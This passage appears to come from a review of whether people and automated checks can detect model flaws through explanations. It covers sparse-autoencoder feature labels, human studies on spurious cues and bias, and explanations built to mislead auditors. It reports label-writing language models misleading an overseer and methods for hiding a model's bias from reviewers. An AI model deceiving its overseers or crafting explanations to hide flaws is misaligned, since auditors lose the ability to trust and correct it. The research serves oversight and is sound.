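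The results depend heavily on the number of groups. The animal figures are for six groups. With four groups, one of the associations still worked in 49% of cases, no less often than without a defence. With five, the other worked in 68%, slightly more often than without a defence. Ten groups brought both down to about 5% or less, but required training ten classifiers.

ConceptGuard also provides a mathematical guarantee that a decision is safe if the number of concepts in the planted combination is at most half the winning margin in the vote. With four classifiers, the margin cannot exceed four, so the guarantee covers combinations of at most two concepts. With six classifiers, it covers at most three. The combinations in the tests had 20 concepts for birds and 17 for animals, so the guarantee does not cover the large reductions in the table, which are experimental results.

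The defence also helps developers more than it helps reviewers. It protects an honest developer whose data someone else has contaminated, because the developer trains the separate classifiers. An outside reviewer who receives a finished model can't apply the defence without the training data, and it doesn't identify the suspicious rule.

### How a language model labels a feature

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to name by hand, so a language model, the explainer, usually writes the labels. If a feature is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", a good label would be "spelling mistakes". To test the label, a second model, the scorer, uses it to predict where the feature is active. The three usual tests differ in what the scorer predicts.

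| Test | The scorer's task |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate how active the feature is on each token |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it |

In simulation, the score is the correlation between estimated and real activations. In the other two, guessing usually scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

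These tests catch labels that are completely wrong, but probably not labels that are slightly wrong in a way that matters. One example is the feature for women's colleges that someone has labeled "private education". In detection, the passages that don't activate the feature are normally a random sample, and few of them will mention private schools. The scorer can therefore tell them from the activating passages almost as well with the false label as with the true one. The test would expose the false label only if it included passages about private schools that are not women's colleges.

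A high score also doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and replaced the parameters with random ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, then had another language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings the original and randomised models had similar scores, especially the larger models. The scores do measure something, because they fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word.

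The likely explanation is that even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature can track that word. Features in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word 'bank'" may then be accurate, but its score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about banks. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every set of scores with those from a randomised model.

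### Accurate labels for the wrong features

Auditors often start with a behaviour and look for features that correlate with it. To guard against chance matches, Enkhbayar's test gives each feature an artificial counterpart that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the behaviour. A feature passes only if it predicts the behaviour clearly better than its counterpart. The target was a false-discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of the 129 features that passed may still be false positives. The test does not check the wording of any label.

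A feature that passes may still have little effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of a model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked one feature as most closely associated with the answer, but switching it off hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point.

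When switching off a feature had an effect, predictions from gradients (the same quantity as in the sensitivity formula) gave the correct direction in 91–97% of cases across four combinations of language model and sparse autoencoder. Predictions from correlations did so in 17–35% of cases. Part of this gap may come from features that are inactive on the last word, because the correlational method predicts no change for them.

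A reviewer with only the labels and the texts behind them can check when a feature is active, but not whether the model relies on it. More data would not necessarily help. Guo and colleagues proved that two models can give the same outputs on every observed text and still respond differently when someone switches a feature off, because switching it off can create activations that no ordinary text produces. Gradients supply the missing information, but a reviewer can compute them only with access to the model's internals.

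### Putting people back into the checking

When language models both write and score the labels, they may share the same blind spots. They may also be dishonest. Lermen and colleagues reported in April 2025 that label-writing models had misled an overseer that saw only the labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one reason to bring people back into the process. Its system shows a person 20 passages that activate a feature, labels from three language models and three scores for each label. The person then decides whether the labels fit and, if not, whether the problem is in the labels or the feature.

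Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours reviewing the 16,384 features of one sparse autoencoder. They could judge only 85 to 106 features by hand in that time, and a classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest. By this method, the labels fitted only 45% to 51% of the features. Most of the others were "noisy", meaning that each feature's passages had nothing coherent in common, so no label could have been right.

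To see what the experts had added, Kim, Lee and colleagues compared the results with a system that used the scores alone. They measured both against a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers behind DECODE had categorised with help from a language model, so the set reflects one person's reading of the categories and is not independent ground truth. The score-only system recognised 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features, depending on the session, but they also put 25% to 45% of the well-explained features in another category, compared with 16% for the score-only system.

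The overall measure was macro-F1, which averages performance over the five categories and equals 1 for a perfect result.

| Who judged the features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |

Group review scores better in the table mainly because adding experts replaced the classifier's guesses with human judgments. The experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those the classifier extended to other features scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Voting on the features that more than one expert had examined made much less difference. Careful reading therefore improves on automatic scores, but at this rate one person would need weeks of full-time work to read the features of a fairly small autoencoder.

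Even a careful reader could not detect some faults from a single label. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Neither label stated anything false, and the expert found the exception only by comparing the two features. Such an exception could be crucial in a safety review.

The order of reading may also matter. One expert usually read the language models' labels before the passages. In one case, the labels agreed on "missing". The expert rejected them because few passages fitted, but later reversed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The reversal may have been right, but the expert made two more like it, and Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute all three to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first interpretation one sees. The other two experts formed their own interpretation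 from the passages first and showed no sign of anchoring.

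## Do honest explanations let people see that a model is flawed?

Reviewers have the easiest task when the explanation is honest, meaning that its labels are accurate, its method is sound and nobody has tampered with it. The flaw is then in the model, which may, for example, have learned to recognise arthritis by the hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. Reviewers who miss such a flaw are unlikely to do better when a developer is hiding it.

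Researchers call a cue like the hospital tag spurious because it predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Several studies in this section gave volunteers a truthful explanation of a model that relied on such a cue, or on a person's gender. These studies test whether people can use a truthful explanation to judge the model correctly, but not whether they can tell a truthful explanation from a false one.

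### Looking for a bias in concept images

For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two animals made of blocks so that participants would not rely on what they already knew. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs pulled in towards the middle of its body, and a "Stretchy" has them pushed outwards. When the legs were in between, colour helped to tell the animals apart, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal. The researchers trained a neural network on pictures of the animals, then changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the output changed. The output depended most on the legs, then on colour, then on block shape.

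All 240 participants had a degree, had watched three training videos and had passed comprehension tests. They judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. One group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's activations, shown as unnamed rows of example pictures with highlighted regions. Another group saw pictures that the researchers had altered step by step to change the network's output. The comparison group saw only 50 pictures sorted into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy", with no further explanation. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 192 people left after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task.

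| Attribute | Correct answer | Concepts | Sorted pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| Colour | Relevant | 32% | 59% | 82% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 32% | 93% | 90% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 19% | 96% | 79% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 32% | 70% | 71% |
| All five | | 32% | 81% | 85% |

The concept group scored below the 50% expected from guessing on every attribute. This is partly because an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlight that covers the whole animal can't show which of them matters. One participant wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Sixt and colleagues expected this difficulty and designed the animals to expose it, so the study is a hard test for highlighted concepts.

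The very low scores are more puzzling, since people who are merely confused should get about half the answers right. The same participant noticed rows that highlighted the animal but not the background, which points to the correct answer about the background, yet four in five people in the group got that question wrong. The study is good evidence that these concept images didn't help, but weaker evidence that concept images push people towards wrong answers.

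Even among people who saw the sorted pictures, only 59% noticed the colour bias. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to hold without exception, so they ruled out colour after seeing a single blue Stretchy. Those who thought in terms of "more likely" did better. Biases in real models are also usually tendencies with many exceptions.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people can spot an AI's flaw from features that repeat across example pictures. They showed 59 people, recruited through a university, pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Beside each picture were five others that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. The features that stayed the same across all five were the ones the AI had used, whether that was the person's distance from the tracks, the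 direction they faced, what they were doing or the scene behind them. An AI that relies on the scene may fail on another stretch of track, so a good reviewer should rate it lower when all five backgrounds match. A training video had warned participants that concept images can be too similar, and that the AI might then fail to recognise other pictures.

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They sensibly gave higher ratings when the five pictures kept the same distance (60.1 against 48.5), the same direction (58.4 against 50.2) and the same action (57.4 against 51.2). The ratings were 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the participants, 67.8% rated the two within five points of each other, 23.7% preferred the repeated background and only 8.5% preferred the varied one. When the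 AI had got the distance wrong, participants on average rated it higher if the background stayed the same, although one would expect that combination from an AI that has learned the background instead of the danger.

Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged which features matter for danger rather than which ones the AI had used, and ignored the scenery because it doesn't affect danger. Some could also have noticed the repeated background but not lowered their ratings for it, because they were asked about the AI's performance and not about flaws. In practice, the repetition would also be less obvious. For example, the pictures might all show rural areas or sunny weather without any scene appearing twice.

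### How many concepts can a reader use?

With named concepts, reviewers don't have to guess what a highlight means, but they have more to read. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier labels a photograph "bedroom" and the explanation is a sum of 37 weighted concepts, starting with +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table.

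They gave 125 online workers shorter lists of concepts, and the workers ticked the ones they could see in a photograph. The ticks produced a score for each of four possible scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as the worker's prediction of the model's answer. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Model's answer predicted |
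|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| Example pictures | | 12 seconds | 60% |

The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would have given the model's answer, so every wrong prediction in the first three rows came from people misjudging what was in the picture. Participants spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were eight, and about 1.4 seconds when there were 32. Most preferred lists of 8 to 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32.

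None of these models had a planted flaw, so the study shows how well people can use a list, not whether they would find a fault in it. Keeping to the recommended limit would also leave out concepts that a reviewer might need, probably including the women's college that came thirtieth of forty in the earlier example. What gets onto the list also depends on which labelled photographs the analyst uses. For an ice hockey arena, one collection produced an honest list whose top concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", while another produced an equally honest list with "plaything" and "road" at the top.

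People do better when they can check each concept against the input. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model, whose concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Some participants had an accurate model, while others had one that sometimes misread aces and sevens because it had learned them from a differently designed deck. Half of the participants could change the concept values with sliders, and 23 of those 52 did so. Outright corrections, which set a concept once to clearly present or clearly absent, made up 72 of their 159 changes with the flawed model but only 11 of 84 with the accurate one.

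These players could see the card, so they noticed that the model had misread it. Correcting the value did not reliably improve their play. Showing the concepts without sliders helped a little. With the flawed model, people who saw the concepts made the correct move 81% of the time, compared with 78% for people who saw only the model's advice. With the accurate model, the figures were 91% and 85%. But comparing the concepts with the cards would not have revealed a bad rule, where the model reads every card correctly and draws the wrong conclusion.

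Furby and colleagues also worked with 12 dermatology clinicians, the only participants in these studies who specialized in the task. Each diagnosed ten pictures of skin lesions with the help of a model that was right about seven of them. When clinicians left the concept values alone, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 82% of the time. When they changed a value, they agreed 66% of the time, which is closer to the model's true accuracy. The researchers conclude that adjusting concepts helps people trust a model to the right degree. The figures don't establish this, because clinicians may well have changed values in just those cases where they already doubted the diagnosis. The study also had no group of clinicians working without the model, so it can't show whether the concepts improved their diagnoses.

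### When people did find spurious cues

The most encouraging results come from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. The image classifiers they studied compute 2,048 features for each picture, then add them up with different weights for each class. They replaced this last step with one that used about 20 features per class. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.2% in one comparison.

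They first tested whether people could predict the classifier's output. Online workers saw visualisations of five features that counted towards an unnamed class, then picked which of three photographs the classifier would most strongly assign to that class. They chose correctly in 63% of cases with the reduced classifier and 36% with the original, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Evidently, a few random features are little help in predicting how the classifier treats a class when thousands of others also count.

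The workers then looked for spurious cues. For each feature, they saw six photographs that activated it strongly, three from each of two classes. They said whether the photographs shared a visual pattern and, if so, described it and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the reduced classifier. The cues they named included chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Wong and colleagues confirmed these two cues by adding a fence or water to other photographs, which the classifier then labeled "ballplayer" or "snorkel".

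Several things made this task easier than the one in the railway study. Each question concerned a single feature, and the two classes usually had little else in common, so the shared pattern stood out. The question was also directly about surroundings, so participants didn't have to decide that reliance on them might be a fault. In the railway study, participants had to keep track of four features at once and then work out that one of the repetitions was bad.

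Covering the whole classifier would take around 20,000 such judgements, at about 20 features for each of 1,000 classes. The experiment also can't show what share of the spurious cues people found, because nobody knew the full set in advance.

Wong and colleagues themselves used the same method to find a flaw in a classifier for toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it because it treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In the reduced version of the retrained model, such words made up 43% of those displayed for the features that counted against toxicity. The retraining had apparently reversed the bias instead of removing it. When the researchers added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the reduced model's verdict changed to "non-toxic" in 74% of cases. The full model's verdict changed in 62% of cases, although the bias was much less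 apparent from its features. Nobody had planted this flaw, but the three researchers knew about the original bias, so they had good reason to pay attention to identity words.

### Known and unknown flaws

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it helps to know what to look for. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues.

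The cues were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. A model counted as flawed if adding its cue to pictures of other classes switched the model's answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time. It counted as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time. Participants saw concept activation vector scores, heat maps of the pixels that influenced the output (saliency maps), the training pictures that most influenced the output, or no explanation. The table gives their median ratings.

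| Explanation | Uninformed: sound model | Uninformed: flawed model | Informed: sound model | Informed: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that had concept scores and knew about the cues had a median below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept scores can help people reject a flawed model, but only if they know which visible cue to look for.

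The table could also mean that knowing about the cues made people stricter without making them better at telling the two models apart. With concept scores, the flawed model's median rating was one point below the sound model's whether or not people knew about the cues, and knowing about them lowered both medians by a point. In signal detection terms, this would be a lower c and an unchanged d′. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but the informed group was less willing to recommend the sound model.

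Concept scores are also limited to the concepts an analyst chooses to test, which careful reading cannot fix. If nobody thinks of hospital tags, the report contains no score for them. The flaw might still affect the other scores. Adebayo and colleagues checked for this in models that estimate a child's bone age from X-rays of the hand. They compared the scores for ordinary medical concepts in a sound model and in one that relied on a hospital tag, and found no statistically significant difference. A reviewer given both reports would have had little basis for preferring one model to the other. When the researchers tested for the tag itself, the score revealed the flaw. They did not detect the blurred background even when they tested for it.

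Heat maps don't require a list of concepts, but they often marked the tag even when the model did not rely on it, which would have raised false alarms.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 reply, disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on that task. The two positions may be compatible, because an explanation can contain information about a flaw even if readers miss it.

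The workers in Wong and colleagues' study found cues that nobody had listed in advance. The features they looked at came from the network itself, so no analyst had to think of chain-link fences first. Methods that discover concepts, such as sparse autoencoders, have this advantage. It isn't enough by itself, since the unhelpful concepts in the study of Peekies and Stretchies also came from the network.

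### Bias through a proxy feature

A reviewer may know exactly what kind of flaw to look for, such as discrimination against women, and still not recognise it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested a model much like the invented recruitment model that marked down women's colleges. They took records of small loans from a lending website and added an invented gender and university for each applicant. One model used gender to predict whether the applicant would repay on time. Another used the university instead, and gave women's colleges a negative weight.

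Each of the 350 participants first saw ten applicants with the model's predictions, and made their own predictions. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The charts were better evidence than these predictions, because a difference of one applicant is far too small to prove that the model treated men and women differently, and participants with the second model didn't see anyone's gender.

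People who saw a chart that included gender were more likely to call the model unfair than people who saw only the predictions. A chart that included the university made no significant difference. That chart was accurate and its label "university" was true, but participants found an innocent reason for the negative bar. One wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Another thought Bryn Mawr might be a women's college and worried about discrimination, but did not know how to recognise it from the charts.

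With either model, the charts also led participants to accept fewer women than people who saw only the predictions did. This happened even with the gender chart, which had helped participants recognise the bias. Noticing a flaw is evidently not enough to stop people from following the model's advice.

Before a second round of ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model had failed a common legal test, under which a disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Some participants with the university model also learned which universities were associated with women. The effects for that model depended on whether participants had the charts.

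| What people learned about the university model | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| It was biased | No significant change | Rated it less fair; decided more fairly |
| It was biased, and which universities were associated with women | Rated it less fair; decisions unchanged | Rated it less fair; decided more fairly |

Much of the improvement in decisions in the bottom right cell, which combines explanations with disclosure, made up for harm that the charts had done in the first round. People given both charts and disclosure recognised the bias more often than people given neither, but they did not decide significantly more fairly.

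Disclosure clearly helped people recognise the bias, which is the more relevant result for someone auditing the model. However, the researchers knew that the model was biased and which feature carried the bias because they had built it that way, whereas an auditor would have to find this out. A table of how each university correlates with gender would be a realistic substitute for part of the disclosure, as an auditor can compile one without knowing whether the model is biased.

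### Charts and heat maps

Direct bias is easier to see, but the form of the explanation still matters. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people seven decisions by a loan model that favoured men. Sex was one of only five inputs. Two applicants differed only in sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them, which was a strong hint that it was biased.

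The researchers compared six common types of chart. Participants understood the model best with bars showing each feature's contribution (a score of 41.2) and worst with if-then rules (23.0). The better they understood it, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted it. A drop in trust was the right response to this model, so developers who promote explanations as a way to build trust may have the wrong goal.

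In follow-up experiments, making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart's design, with the same biased model, also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, because people perceived less bias. Their understanding of the individual decisions hardly changed. This effect is small, but it means a developer could choose a truthful chart that makes the bias less noticeable, which is close to designing an explanation to mislead.

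Heat maps did worse in a study of face recognition. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, asked 40 people to compare maps from a fair model and a biased one, 32 times each. The fair model was trained on a balanced set of faces. In the training data for the biased models, either dark-skinned or light-skinned faces appeared only from the front. People favoured the fair model in 52.8% of comparisons, close to chance, when the bias concerned dark-skinned faces, but chose the biased model in 58.1% when it concerned light-skinned faces. Their confidence was not reliably related to which model was fair.

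These maps named no concepts, so we can conclude little from the result about concept labels, but it helps explain why people want such labels. A heat map can show that the area around the eyes influenced the output, but the fact that the model has seen these faces only from the front has no location in the picture. A reader would have to infer it from how the maps differ across many faces.

### Would trained reviewers do better?

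Most participants in these studies were students or online workers. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants rated their knowledge of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, 22 participants called themselves experts. The percentages are not reliable estimates of how a professional auditor would perform.

Some of the failures occurred because the volunteers lacked knowledge that a trained reviewer would have. A specialist in lending discrimination would recognise the names of women's colleges or look them up. Someone who has worked with image classifiers would probably not need a training video to know that a repeated background is a warning sign. Auditors also have hours, rather than the seconds the volunteers had, and may be able to run the model themselves. Submitting the same loan application twice,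 once with a women's college and once with a mixed one, would expose the proxy feature without any explanation.

Yet more experienced participants had trouble too. About half of the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trained a model, but the uninformed group still did not reject the flawed models. In the DECODE study, even an interpretability researcher showed signs of anchoring. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that knowledge of machine learning would do little to help people recognise concepts in photographs, a task that requires looking carefully many times.

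Volunteers also had advantages that a working reviewer lacks. Researchers had chosen strong, simple flaws, prepared the relevant explanations and often asked about the right attribute by name. Sixt and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer. A professional may read hundreds of explanations of sound models before seeing one of a flawed model, with nobody to say which attribute matters.

Training seems most likely to help reviewers with flaws that are visible in the explanation but hard to interpret, such as the negative bar for a women's college. It can't help them read a score that isn't in the report. If a list of medical concepts leaves out "hospital tag", an expert sees the same list as a volunteer, but her expertise may prompt her to ask for another test.

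## Do people notice explanations made to mislead them?

An honest explanation of a flawed model may reveal the flaw to a careful reader. Someone who wants to hide the flaw can leave it out of the explanation, surround it with irrelevant detail or invent a different reason for the model's decisions. Researchers have tried all three on volunteers, but they mostly measured whether the explanations changed what people believed or did, which is easier than measuring whether people could tell them from honest ones. The explanations cited ordinary inputs, such as age or prior arrests, or argued for an answer in plain sentences. None of the studies falsified the labels on a model's internals.

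### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two, along with three surrogates that differed in which of the four facts they mentioned. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's rules or a surrogate, each with its fidelity score, and then said whether they would trust the model.

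| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Nearly all the students rejected the model when race and gender were visible in the explanations, but most accepted it when they were missing. The students' written reasons confirm that this difference decided their answers. All of them had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, but it evidently did not prevent the effect.

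Each group had only about ten students, so one person's answer moves a percentage by about ten points. The jump from 10% to 70% is still unlikely to be chance. The rise from 70% to 88% represents perhaps two people, so it is weak evidence that adding respected features makes an explanation more persuasive. The paper's headline claim, that the most misleading explanation made students 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, is also fragile. The 9.1% it depends on was probably one student, and a second would have halved the ratio.

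The students had little chance of detecting the deception. Nobody asked them whether the explanation might be incomplete, and nothing else they could see contradicted it. The researchers had tailored the explanation to these same students' preferences, and the question described it as the product of "state-of-the-art ML". The study therefore shows that people judge a model by the inputs they see listed, as assumed in the proof about perfect fidelity. It does not show whether they can spot a false explanation.

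The other six students used an interactive version that let them ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders. The software returned rules organised by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with six people, the true share of people who would trust it could be anywhere from almost zero to over 60%. The answers were also truthful. A developer who removes race from a printed explanation could remove it from the answers too, unless the reviewer can query the model directly.

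### Misleading with true information

A developer can also disclose a lot and still hide the one fact that matters. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this with a deliberately crude model that predicts who will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and a pass for everyone else. The model is right 93.7% of the time, but only because most people pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

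The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass the exam. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw the statistics, charts of the candidate's scores, and three similar candidates with their real exam results. All of this information was accurate.

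People who saw everything agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Some of this agreement may have been reasonable, since the results of similar candidates are evidence about whether a candidate will pass. But this group also agreed with more of the model's mistakes, 89.3% compared with 75.3%. Their average on a trust scale was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information.

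The effect on judgements of fairness was weaker. People with more information rated the model fairer across races (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9), but their ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's full rule, and only three people worked out part of it.

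The similar candidates probably helped hide the rule. Most Black men in the data had passed, so their real results looked unremarkable. If the researchers had shown the model's predictions for these men instead, a row of predicted failures would have made the pattern much easier to see.

Advice on writing good explanations can also be used to mislead people. Psychological research suggests that people like explanations that are selective, compare options, avoid statistics and sound like conversation. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used each of these findings to promote a route that suited the AI's owner, such as a shopkeeper who wants more passing traffic. Fifty people chose a route on a map marked with travel times, then read a recommendation and chose again. At the end, they picked one of the AI systems, or none, for their own car.

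| Style of explanation | Persuaded people to switch | Picked for own car |
|---|---|---|
| Long, true remarks about route planning in general | Over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Formulas for distance and speed | 15% | 6% |
| Flattery | 18% | 4% |
| Plain table ranking routes by speed | 10.7% | Not offered |

Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. The plain table came from a later test of the researchers' own guidelines for honest design. It also accompanied a bad recommendation, so the recommendation alone may explain about a quarter of the switching under the two most successful styles. Switching does not prove that people thought the new route was better, because a few extra minutes had no consequences in an online experiment. The long, true remarks are the most relevant to an auditor, because checking each statement would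 have found nothing false. A report that lists hundreds of accurate concept labels might mislead reviewers in the same way, although nobody has tested this.

### Reasons with no connection to the model

Explanations can also be made up. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a common format that scores how strongly each input counts for or against the AI's recommendation. They recorded how 272 people responded to such scores and trained a small neural network to predict those people's decisions. They then adjusted random scores until the network predicted the decision they wanted, for example "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not reoffend" for white ones. The scores had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation, but otherwise had no connection to how the AI worked.

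About 900 new participants made decisions in one of four tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending, spotting biased text, or spotting toxic text. Some saw the invented scores, and others saw scores from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. The invented scores made people's decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures of error rates in every task except spotting toxic text, where the effect was borderline.

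People nevertheless rated the invented scores about as useful, transparent and understandable as the genuine ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't detect anything abnormal. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because the questionnaire had no question about this and each participant saw only one type of explanation. Their second experiment provides a better reason to distrust such ratings. When they used the same technique to help people, decisions became more accurate in three of the four tasks, but again the ratings did not change significantly. If ratings stay the same whether the scores help or mislead people, a reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation does not indicate whether it is misleading.

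Made-up explanations don't always persuade people. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess from the lyrics and a 20-second clip whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. After guessing, participants saw predictions from an AI that supposedly knew only the title, artist, country and lyrics. There was no AI, and the researchers had set the predictions to be correct 50% of the time. Half of the participants also saw "bogus explanations", which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song.

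Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 given none. This difference could easily be chance, and on average people in both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The study is evidence that the explanations failed to persuade people, but not that they put people off. People given explanations were also more doubtful that the AI could predict the next winner, yet they reported trusting it slightly more. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so that result is weak too.

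The two groups were not well matched. Before seeing any predictions, the people who would get explanations guessed 70% of the songs correctly, compared with 63% in the other group, so they had less reason to switch. Drivers in the route study switched far more often, even though they, like these participants, had committed to an answer first. Perhaps people who have just heard a song trust their own judgment over an AI that has only the lyrics.

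### Arguments for wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. These arguments show how people respond to a confident explanation for a false answer, though the arguments don't describe a model's inner workings.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, recruited 589 people to rate statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict on the statement, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older language model. For news headlines, a wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most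 of the change thus came from the verdict, and the deceptive reason increased the verdict's effect by a little over 40%.

The researchers also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, though they had not planned this comparison in advance. This may be because people who already believe a true headline can't become much more confident when an honest explanation confirms it, but can become much less confident when a deceptive one disputes it.

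Faulty logic made some deceptive explanations less effective. An explanation counted as logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. For false headlines, invalid explanations led to significantly lower belief than valid ones, with an estimated effect of −0.35. For true headlines, the estimated effect was −0.31 and was not significant. The two estimates are almost the same, so the apparent contrast may be noise, although Danry and colleagues conclude that logic matters only for false headlines.

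MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a short summary of the study, recommends teaching people logical thinking. But participants in the experiment received no such training, and those who did well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were no better protected than others. Logical thinking would help even less with concept labels, because a label such as "private education" is not an argument and has no reasoning to check.

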